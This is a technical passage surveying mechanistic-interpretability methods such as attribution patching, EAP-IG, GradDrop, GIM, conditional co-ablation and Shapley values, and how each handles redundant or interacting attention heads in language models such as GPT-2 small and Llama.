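The gradient in the clean run, which most researchers use, approximates the noising effect, while the gradient in the corrupted run approximates the denoising effect. In the earlier example of Y = z², the stream is 1 in the corrupted run, M adds 2 and the bypass adds 3.

| Effect of M | Exact | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 20 | 24 (clean run) |
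| Denoising | 8 | 4 (corrupted run) |
| Difference | 12 | 20 |

The difference between the two exact patching effects equals the interaction, but the difference between their gradient estimates includes an extra term. With constant curvature H, the estimates differ by uᵀH(u + v), whereas INT = uᵀHv. The extra term, uᵀHu, comes from the output's curvature along M's own change, so it would be there even if the bypass never changed. In the saturated example, the clean gradient gives 0.02 and the corrupted gradient gives 0.84, although INT is zero. Disagreement between the two gradients is therefore not evidence of an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two directions using exact patching, so their results do not have this problem.

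### A correct estimate can still miss the combination

In the saturated example, the gradient gives the wrong value for M's own effect. Even a gradient that gives this effect exactly can miss M's interactions with other components. The four rules for combining M and N show this, because each is linear in M when N is fixed, so the gradients equal the exact effects.

| Rule | Noising effect = clean gradient | Denoising effect = corrupted gradient | Gradient averaged from corrupted to clean |
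|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Under OR, the clean gradient is zero for both M and N. This correctly predicts that corrupting either one alone has no effect, but corrupting both removes the whole output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that, in circuit searches, gradient scores miss every connection into an OR gate when they approximate noising, and every connection into an AND gate when they approximate denoising.

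### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues tried to fix saturation with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m = 5 equal steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and average the gradients over them. If M changes linearly as the prompts blend, this raises the estimate in the saturated example from 0.02 to 0.78, close to the true 0.88.

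The averaging also changes how the score treats interactions, because the blended prompt moves every component at once. In the last column of the table, M gets half the credit under OR, so the method would no longer overlook it. But M gets the same score under AND, and zero under exclusive-or. In the Y = z² example, the fully averaged score is 14, halfway between the denoising effect of 8 and the noising effect of 20. Integrated gradients can reduce the error from saturation, but they split an interaction's effect between the components without showing that the interaction exists.

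This may explain a puzzling result. Hanna and colleagues expected EAP-IG to approximate exact noising scores better than EAP does, but in GPT-2 small its errors were only slightly smaller. EAP-IG's scores did correlate better with the exact ones, with correlations above 0.8 on all six tasks.

The circuits improved more clearly. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, whereas EAP-IG gave a high score to a crucial connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, the circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients worked almost as well as EAP-IG, which was clearly better only on subject-verb agreement.

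Exact patching did not always produce the best circuit. On a task where the model named a word's category, one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, but exact patching did not. Exact patching scores have no approximation error, so the shortfall must have another cause, such as interactions between connections or the way the search assembles the circuit.

### Recomputed attention and GradDrop

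Kramár and colleagues keep the single gradient from the clean run but correct it in two places. They call the result AtP\*.

For saturated attention, they calculate the softmax step exactly instead of approximating it. To score a query, they:

1. save the query from the corrupted run
2. combine it with the keys from the clean run to get the patched attention weights
3. multiply the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to the weights

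Keys get a similar treatment. Correcting all the keys and queries costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other correction deals with cancellation. Suppose a component directly adds 10 to the output, but a later layer responds by subtracting 9.5, so the true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 5%, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true value.

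GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, makes a new estimate each time and averages the absolute values. In a 12-layer model, blocking the opposing layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.025. GradDrop divides the total, 10.25, by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the zero from the component's own layer, which gives 0.93. That is too high, but it keeps the component on the shortlist for exact patching. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves this extra computation.

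Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. AtP easily beat patching components in random order and several schemes for patching them in groups, and AtP\* missed fewer important components than AtP. In two of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, which suggests strong cancellation. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair.

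GradDrop is relevant to self-repair because it can raise the score of a component whose effect later layers counteract. But it takes all its activations from the clean run, where a backup component stays dormant. The tests could not have revealed this limitation because they treated the exact effect of noising each component alone as the right answer. A method that matched those effects perfectly would still give M and N scores of zero under OR.

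The check for components that AtP\* has missed does respond to redundancy. Kramár and colleagues patch random sets that include each component with probability p, then compare the average effect of sets with and without a given component. They show that if components interact only in pairs, the expected difference is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with other components. For M under OR with p = 1/2, this is 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. They treat the extra term as a bias, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure single effects, but it is also the only part of M's score that reflects N's role.

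### Changing backpropagation to allow for interactions

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method meant to estimate joint effects. GIM starts from a form of redundancy inside a single attention head.

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so that it outputs 1. The softmax calculates these weights from attention scores. If a researcher removes the score for one of the first two positions, the softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores drops the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The gradient for score j is

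∂Y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s stands for the weights and gₖ for the rate at which Y changes with weight k. If every position with substantial weight contributes equally, the differences in the brackets vanish and so does the gradient.

GIM leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass.

To keep the softmax gradient from vanishing, Edin and colleagues recalculate the weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even. In the example, the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the gradient for the first score is 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the third weight rises to 0.066 and the gradient to 0.031, ignoring a constant factor. The third position has a different value from the other two, so giving it more weight restores some of the gradient.

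GIM also treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, such as queries and keys. If X = 3 and the network computes 4X × 5X = 180, setting X to zero lowers the output by 180. The ordinary estimate multiplies X by the gradient, 120, and gets 360 because it counts the change once through each factor. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. But if a component affects only one factor, the ordinary estimate is already correct and halving makes it wrong. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse.

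Edin and colleagues evaluated GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four kinds of task and four models of up to eight billion parameters. The benchmark's main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for random circuits. But a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slaying the Hydra*, a paper on learning which sets of components to patch, that CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model. On CMD, which penalises any departure from the model's performance, GIM only equalled EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

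Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The temperature change also brought gradient estimates closer to the effect of removing the two largest scores together, but it seems to contribute the least of the three changes. They removed each change in turn while using GIM to find the most important words in a text. In one test with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature change, to 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and to 0.09 without the halving. The order was similar for most of the other models and datasets.

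They also question whether a gradient should always estimate a joint effect. If a change to an early component alters only one of several redundant attention scores, the individual effect is the right one to estimate. GIM assumes that the change alters all of them.

### When redundancy inflates a gradient score

Redundant components do not always get low gradient scores. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then compared the gradient for each component's weights with the damage from ablating it. Unlike attribution patching, this gradient score measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights and does not involve a corrupted prompt.

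The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18. Gradients tended to rank heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low. In the sorting models, ablating one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

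Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict. This overstates the surplus because 3.1 is the average for one component, not the group's total. The models had about 3.5 overrated heads each, so their separate effects would add up to roughly 11 points. The surplus also varied between models. One lost 73 points from the joint ablation and nothing from the individual ones, while another lost 14 points jointly and 9 individually, which leaves no surplus. Still, the average result suggests that the gradients were partly right about these heads, which mattered as a group even though most of them could be removed one at a time with little effect.

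### Finding the IOI backups in the intact model

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small provide a direct test of whether these scores can reveal hidden redundancy. Gong and colleagues left the name movers in place, ranked the other 141 heads by each score and checked how highly the eight documented backups placed. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

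| Score in the intact model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| AtP | 0.650 |
| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |

All four do better than chance, probably because several backups already contribute to the answer in the normal model. None would help much in a search for backups, since only eight of the 141 heads are backups. AtP\* scored 0.098 on average precision, which emphasizes the top of the ranking, compared with about 0.06 for a random ordering.

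Ablating each head directly involves no approximation, yet it did no better than AtP, so more accurate estimates of single effects would not solve the problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based only on these quantities can tell them apart. The proof does not strictly cover EAP-IG, which also uses gradients from blended prompts, but blending the prompts does not disable the name movers while leaving the rest of the model intact.

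Gong and colleagues instead calculated AtP\* with and without the name movers and ranked heads by the change. This raised the ROC-AUC of AtP\* to 0.938, almost equal to the 0.941 of their own conditional method.

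## Can testing components under two conditions recover what one patch misses?

Scoring each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, located the IOI backups much better than scoring it once. Two search methods use similar comparisons. Chen and colleagues patch each connection in a clean run and again in a corrupted run. Gong and colleagues ablate each head in the normal model and again after removing a group of heads chosen by the researcher.

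### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues classify components that receive input from several earlier ones as AND, OR or ADDER gates, where an ADDER sums its inputs. As with M and N, noising detects the inputs of an AND gate, denoising detects those of an OR gate, and both detect those of an ADDER. So they search for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the results.

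| In the noising circuit? | In the denoising circuit? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

The sorting works cleanly if the search scores each connection with all the others intact, as EAP does. Other searches delete connections as they go. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose loss barely changes the result. Given M OR N, if ACDC tests M's connection first, it deletes that connection because N keeps the output at 1. It then keeps N's connection, which has become essential. In the opposite order, it would keep M's. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all the connections at once, also keeps only one of the two, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.

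This causes some connections to be mislabeled. ACDC finds both connections of the OR gate when it denoises, so the one it also kept when noising appears in both circuits and gets the ADDER label. One connection of every AND gate also gets the ADDER label, because ACDC finds both when noising and keeps one when denoising.

### Two definitions of completeness

By Wang and colleagues' definition, a circuit is complete if the mismatch

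|score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|

is small for every set K of the circuit's heads. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, point out that K can be empty, so an unfaithful circuit automatically counts as incomplete. This has odd consequences. Suppose component A does the whole task, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit with A and the +1 component gives wrong answers, so it is incomplete, and a researcher can make it complete by taking something out.

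Chen and colleagues instead define a circuit's completeness by how much damage removing it does to the model, with more damage meaning a more complete circuit. They do this because nobody can test every K, and estimates from samples are unstable. With 30 random choices of K, the mismatch had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 across runs of three existing search methods, compared with about 0.1 for the damage from removing the whole circuit.

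Both definitions count a circuit that keeps only M from an OR gate as incomplete, because the model still works without M. They disagree about a circuit that keeps only M from an AND gate. Chen and colleagues' definition counts it as complete because removing M stops the model from producing the output, although M could not produce it alone.

Chen and colleagues use their definition to work out the smallest circuit that meets each goal. A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate, while a complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. This would explain why most circuit searches use noising. Researchers usually want small, faithful circuits, and noising finds the connections those circuits need.

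### What the combined search gains

To get both properties, Chen and colleagues combine the two directions in each search. Their version of ACDC deletes a connection only if the changes in the clean and corrupted runs add up to less than a threshold. Their version of EAP adds the scores from the clean and corrupted gradients, and their version of Edge Pruning averages two separately learned masks. Combining the directions at most doubles the computation.

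They tested the method in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a form of agreement in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". On all three tasks, removing the combined circuits hurt the model's performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size. The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after they removed 1,000 connections, so lower values mean more complete circuits.

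| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Denoising alone provides most of the improvement, but denoising circuits are clearly less faithful to the model's behaviour than noising or combined circuits of the same size.

If a noising search picks one connection from each OR gate more or less arbitrarily, repeated searches should give different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair of circuits. Combining the directions reduced the average count in every case. These are the reductions for circuits with 1,000 connections.

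| Search method | IOI | Greater-Than | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

Two such circuits could differ on as many as 2,000 connections, so the largest reduction is about 5% of that maximum. Chen and colleagues give the reductions but not the original counts, so we can't tell what fraction of the variation was removed. The small values for EAP fit their explanation, because EAP leaves out both inputs of an OR gate instead of arbitrarily keeping one. But averaging two masks would probably make Edge Pruning more stable even in a model without OR gates.

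In the preprint of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits do not differ significantly from noising circuits in faithfulness, which makes it difficult to show that the combined circuits are better. Their theory predicts this, since one connection from each OR gate is enough for faithfulness. The exception is EAP, which finds no OR connections when noising and whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful.

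In the conference version, Chen and colleagues add a possible use, which is to find and remove the circuit behind a model's harmful answers. The model's accuracy at reproducing those answers fell from 92.7% to 29.2% when they removed an EAP circuit, 31.4% with an Edge Pruning circuit and 13.2% with a combined one. They do not report how much each removal damaged the model's other abilities, so removing the combined circuit may simply have done more general damage.

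### Why the two circuits must match in size

The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. Suppose an ADDER connection has an effect of 0.3 in both directions. If the noising search keeps effects above 0.2 and the denoising search keeps effects above 0.4, the connection is mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 and found the fewest signs of mislabelling when the sizes were about equal. The best ratio of noising to denoising connections was between 1.03 and 1.12 for every method and task, so they treat it as 1.

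If two circuits have the same number of connections, the number found only in the first equals the number found only in the second. The comparison therefore produces equal numbers of AND and OR connections, whatever the model computes. The proportions of the three types in the combined circuits are not much more informative, because they vary with the search method. ACDC gives nearly equal numbers of all three types, while EAP gives far fewer OR connections.

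An experiment on IOI gives better evidence that the gate labels are meaningful. Chen and colleagues removed one of two inputs to a gate and measured how much of the gate's effect on the output remained, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The effect fell from 0.50 to between 0.02 and 0.04 for AND gates, from 0.65 to about half that for ADDER gates, and only from 0.28 to 0.27 for OR gates. The sorting guarantees part of this pattern because it selects OR connections for their small noising effects.

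The searches did not use the roles of the connected heads, so those roles provide a more independent check. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head that both feed an induction head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

### Are three gates enough?

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be broken down into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In the conference version, they acknowledge that networks may also contain exclusive-or gates, which the comparison cannot identify, but say that the three labels still cover every connection in the two circuits. This is true by definition, because a connection that at least one search found must be in the first circuit only, the second only, or both, but the label it gets may be wrong.

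With exclusive-or, noising M and denoising M both change the output, so M gets the ADDER label. Removing M and N together would expose the mistake, because this restores the original output in an exclusive-or but does more damage in an ADDER than removing either one. The combined version of EAP would miss the gate, because M's gradient is −1 in the clean run and +1 in the corrupted run, and the two cancel when added.

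Inhibition causes a different mistake. Suppose N blocks M, so the output is 1 only when M is on and N is off. M and N are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted prompt, so the output is 0 in either case.

| Component | Output after noising it | Output after denoising it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 1 | OR |
| N | 1 | 0 | AND |

One gate gets two labels, neither of which shows that N blocks M. Simple subtraction, in which N lowers the output by a fixed amount, gets the ADDER label. This label describes the arithmetic correctly but doesn't show that N works against M, because the searches measure the size of a change and not its direction.

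A backup that another component keeps switched off is even harder to detect. In an example from Niels and Iván, components B1 and B2 can both do part of a task, but B1 normally inhibits B2. If the corrupted prompt doesn't activate B2 either, B2 is inactive on both prompts. Patching its output then changes nothing in either direction, so neither search includes its connection to the output. To detect B2, a researcher has to disable B1 while keeping the clean prompt.

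### Removing part of the circuit first

Gong and colleagues do this with a method they call conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers. CoAx then measures each remaining head's ablation effect twice and ranks the heads by

growth = size of the effect after removing the primary set − size of the effect in the intact model

The size of an effect takes in the whole output, not only the two names. If ablating a head changes the logit of token i by vᵢ, the size is the average over prompts of

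Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is a variance. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero, as it should, because the softmax probabilities stay the same.

The four rules for the primary set M and the candidate N show what growth detects. Size here is the square of the effect.

| Rule | Effect of removing N, M in place | Effect of removing N, M removed | Growth |
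|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Growth separates redundancy from the other cases, as intended, but it gives exclusive-or the same score as a sum because the effect changes sign without changing size. Something similar may happen with the backup head L11H2, whose average effect on the logit difference changed sign but became smaller when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name movers.

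### What the intact model cannot reveal

To prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, Gong and colleagues construct a network with the output

Y = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and b is the activation of the backup, which is 1 throughout. Multiplied out, this is q + b − qb, the OR rule.

In the intact model q is 1, so b drops out of the equation. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. A component with an activation of 1 and no connection to the output has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as the backup. Removing the primary set leaves Y = b. Ablating the backup then changes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the unconnected component still has no effect.

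The proof shows that such a network can exist, but real backups may not be this well hidden. It also leaves out other kinds of information from the intact model. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name identifies the eight backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely their output strength tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93. Both rankings require some knowledge of the name movers but no ablation.

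### One measurement for interactions of every order

When the primary set is gone, the change in a candidate's effect combines all of its interactions with that set. Take a primary set of A and B and a candidate U. If we expand the joint losses E(A, B, U) and E(A, B) with Theorem 4.1 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues and subtract, every term that lacks U cancels:

E(A, B, U) − E(A, B) = E(U) + xINT(A, U) + xINT(B, U) + xINT(A, B, U)

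The left side is U's effect after A and B are removed. Subtracting E(U), its effect in the intact model, leaves the three cross-interactions. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such terms, and CoAx obtains their sum without measuring them separately. For 141 candidate heads, it needs 283 runs per prompt in addition to the clean run.

Pairwise cross-interactions miss cases where any one of three heads is enough to produce the output. A head's effect appears only when the other two are removed. If a researcher removes only one, testing a second shows no effect because the third still produces the output.

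The sum does not show which member of the primary set a candidate interacts with, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. The sum is also an exact formula for the change in the logits, whereas the growth score compares squared sizes. For the IOI backups, the higher-order terms mattered little. Adding up only the pairwise terms took 567 runs and gave a ROC-AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for CoAx.

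### How well does it find the IOI backups?

The 0.941 depends on subtracting each head's effect in the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers are removed gives 0.758, because heads that were important all along also rank highly.

The choice of primary set matters too. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these groups instead gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method still works when the primary set is incomplete, and removing just one name mover gave 0.94. It works less well when the set includes irrelevant heads, and adding four of them to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

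The test may be too easy for two reasons. First, all eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score that favours late heads would do well, but CoAx still reaches 0.909 when it ranks only the heads in those layers. Second, Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which gives an advantage to any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built another list from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. It has five heads, three of them among the original eight, and CoAx identifies them with a ROC-AUC of 0.983.

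They also tested whether adding the top eight heads makes the circuit more complete. They measured incompleteness as the gap between how much the full model and the circuit lose when the name movers are removed, which is a version of Wang and colleagues' test with a single choice of K. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without the backups reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

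Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with each score's top eight heads, and measured how far the resulting logit differences were from those after removing the name movers and the eight known backups. The table compares CoAx with simpler scores, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| Score | ROC-AUC | Incompleteness | Distance from removing the known backups |
|---|---|---|---|
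| CoAx (difference in size) | 0.941 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of the two sizes | 0.984 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Change in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.971 | not reported | 1.33 |
| Size after removal only | 0.758 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Similarity to the name movers' output strength | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random heads | 0.5 (expected) | 0.50 | 1.24 |

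Dividing the two effect sizes works at least as well as subtracting them, though the gap between the two methods' ROC-AUC values is not statistically clear. Gong and colleagues prefer subtracting because the interaction formula applies directly to the result and because dividing by an effect close to zero is unstable.

The incompleteness column is a weak test of whether a method has found the backups. The score that uses only the size after removal has the best value, yet only one of its top eight heads is a known backup. The complete published circuit scores 0.30, worse than the CoAx version. In the last column, CoAx does better than random heads by a modest 0.25.

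Judging the heads by total damage would have been even more misleading. Removing the known backups along with the name movers left the model's accuracy at 71%, while removing the heads chosen by AtP\* left it at 18%. The AtP\* heads would look like the better addition to the circuit under Chen and colleagues' definition of completeness, although none of them is a known backup.

### Does growth distinguish backups from counterweights?

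In the simplest case, growth distinguishes counterweights from backups. A counterweight that only subtracts part of the core's output has a smaller effect once the core is gone, so its growth is negative. Ranking components by the change in their direct effect doesn't exclude counterweights in this way, and the top eight repeatedly included L10H7, a negative name mover. But a counterweight that also makes a positive contribution of its own, like the neuron in Mistral, would show positive growth and look like a backup.

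Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them at once. The average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This rise is almost linear, as expected of a counterweight, though averaging over prompts could again hide sudden switches.

### Results beyond the known backups

No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. They removed a primary set, held one other head at its normal output so that it could not respond, and recorded the further loss. They tested four primary sets, two on IOI and two on repeating a sequence of random tokens, with three prompt templates for each set.

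| Primary set | Task | Average rank correlation between growth and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | IOI | +0.204 |
| Induction heads | Repeated tokens | +0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | IOI | +0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Repeated tokens | +0.030 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests, but the overall average was only +0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). Growth is therefore related to repair, but too weakly to predict how much a given head contributes.

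Even the name movers' figure is low, although CoAx finds their backups so well. This may be partly because ROC-AUC only measures whether eight heads rank above the others, while a rank correlation also depends on the order of more than a hundred heads that hardly matter. The two quantities also measure different things. On IOI, less than 1% of the size of each backup's effect concerned the choice between the two names, which is all the repair measure records. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varies considerably between heads and prompts, so the target may also be noisy.

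The last experiment covered eight other models with up to eight billion parameters. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads in each model, then removed ten more heads selected by a score, and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads. The heads selected by CoAx did more damage than random ones in all eight models, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families, though the average falls to 3.6 without one Qwen model. But AtP\*, which scored heads without removing any first, averaged 6.9, and ordinary single-head ablation beat CoAx in three models. Since scores from the intact model do about as well, many of the heads CoAx selected were probably already important rather than dormant.

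### What each method must know in advance

Chen and colleagues' search needs paired prompts and two circuits of similar size, but no knowledge of how the model does the task. It can find redundant components if their activations differ between the two prompts, but not a component that is inactive on both. It may also mislabel components that block each other.

CoAx needs no corrupted prompt and works with several kinds of ablation. Its ROC-AUC on the IOI backups was between 0.94 and 0.97 whether Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros, averages, samples from other prompts or random noise. CoAx can expose silent components only if they respond to the loss of the primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat choosing that set as a separate problem.

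A search in the right direction could supply CoAx with a starting set of primary heads. With pABC prompts, denoising ranks two of the name movers at the top, which is enough for CoAx to find most of the backups. Noising would be a poor starting point because it ranks one of those two near the bottom. If neither direction reveals the primary heads, the remaining option is to try many possible sets. GPT-2 small has 487,344 groups of three heads, and CoAx would need 142 new runs per prompt for each group.

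## Can sets of components be scored without trying every combination?

A researcher who does not know which heads to remove first could patch sets of heads to find which sets matter. In GPT-2 small, it is easy to test every pair and triple but impossible to test every set as large as the IOI circuit. The times below assume one prompt pair and a computer that completes 1,000 runs per second.

| Sets of GPT-2 small's 144 heads | Number of sets | Time |
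|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| Triples | 487,344 | 8 minutes |
| Sets of 26, the size of the IOI circuit | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10¹⁸ years |
| All sets | 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³² years |

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which can form 178 million triples, so testing every combination is feasible only for a short list of heads. Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, but they took those ten from a circuit that other researchers had already mapped.

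Researchers have avoided the full search by averaging over random sets and by using gradient descent to look for good ones.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. To apply it to a network, start with every component corrupted and make them clean one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average rise in the output when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders:

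φ(M) = average of [v(R with M) − v(R)]

Here R is the set of components that come before M in the order, and v(R) is the output when only the components in R are clean. With two components, M comes either first or second.

| Rule | Gain when M comes first | Gain when M comes second | Shapley value of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | 0 |

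The first gain is M's denoising effect and the second is its noising effect, so the Shapley value is PIE + INT/2. For larger sets, Theorem 4.1 gives

φ(M) = E(M) + Σ xINT(T)/|T|

where the sum runs over every set T that contains M and at least one other component. Each cross-interaction is split equally among its members. The values therefore add up to the total effect, which single-head scores often fail to do.

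But we can't tell from these values how M and N interact. Each gets 1/2 under AND and under OR, and each would also get 1/2 if it independently added 1/2 to the output. M and N are interchangeable in all three cases and the total is 1, so any method that gives interchangeable components equal scores, and whose scores add up to the total, must give each of them 1/2.

In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to image classifiers. The largest, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, the units that scan an image for patterns. They removed filters one at a time in random orders, fixing each removed filter's output at its average, and recorded each drop in accuracy. To save time, they abandoned an order once the network no longer worked, and stopped sampling a filter once they could tell whether it belonged in the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the work about tenfold.

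Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for the filters behind single classes, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class hurt performance on that class more than removing the filters that each do the most damage when removed alone. So averaging a component's effect over many states of the network finds important components that a single removal misses.

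The motivating example for the method is a pair of neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. If the harm is as large as the help, each neuron has a Shapley value of zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing.

### Learning the interactions from random sets

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also sample random sets, but they fit a simpler model to the results instead of averaging them. In their experiment on attention heads, they:

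1. switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing their outputs
2. recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions each time
3. trained decision trees to predict the accuracy from which heads were on
4. extracted the largest interactions from the trees

The trees take little compute to evaluate, and a researcher can use them to compute Shapley values without running the language model again. The researcher can also compute scores for pairs, which do show the type of interaction. One such score takes the output with both components on, subtracts the two outputs with only one on, adds the output with neither on, and averages the result over the states of the other components. It is +1 for AND and −1 for OR, but opposite interactions can cancel in the average, as in a majority vote.

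Random sets can also reveal that any one of three heads is enough to produce the output. Noising pairs of heads in a clean run cannot reveal this, because the remaining head still produces the output. In a random set, the third head is off about half the time, and the other two then act as an ordinary two-head OR.

The method relies on a pattern in which, when many components interact, smaller groups of them usually interact too. Butler and colleagues found this pattern for words and image patches, where over 80% of the expected smaller-group interactions were present, but they did not test it for attention heads. An exclusive-or of three components lacks the pattern, and their simulations confirm that the trees do poorly there.

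The search covered three layers, or 96 heads, at a time. Pruning heads according to the trees kept the model more accurate than pruning them according to a linear model without interactions. Interactions also accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

A linear model, which ignores interactions, may be enough for some purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for mathematics. A linear method with 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. But the original budget for ProxySPEX was 5,000 evaluations, so this is weak evidence that modelling interactions adds nothing.

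### Searching for the set with the largest effect

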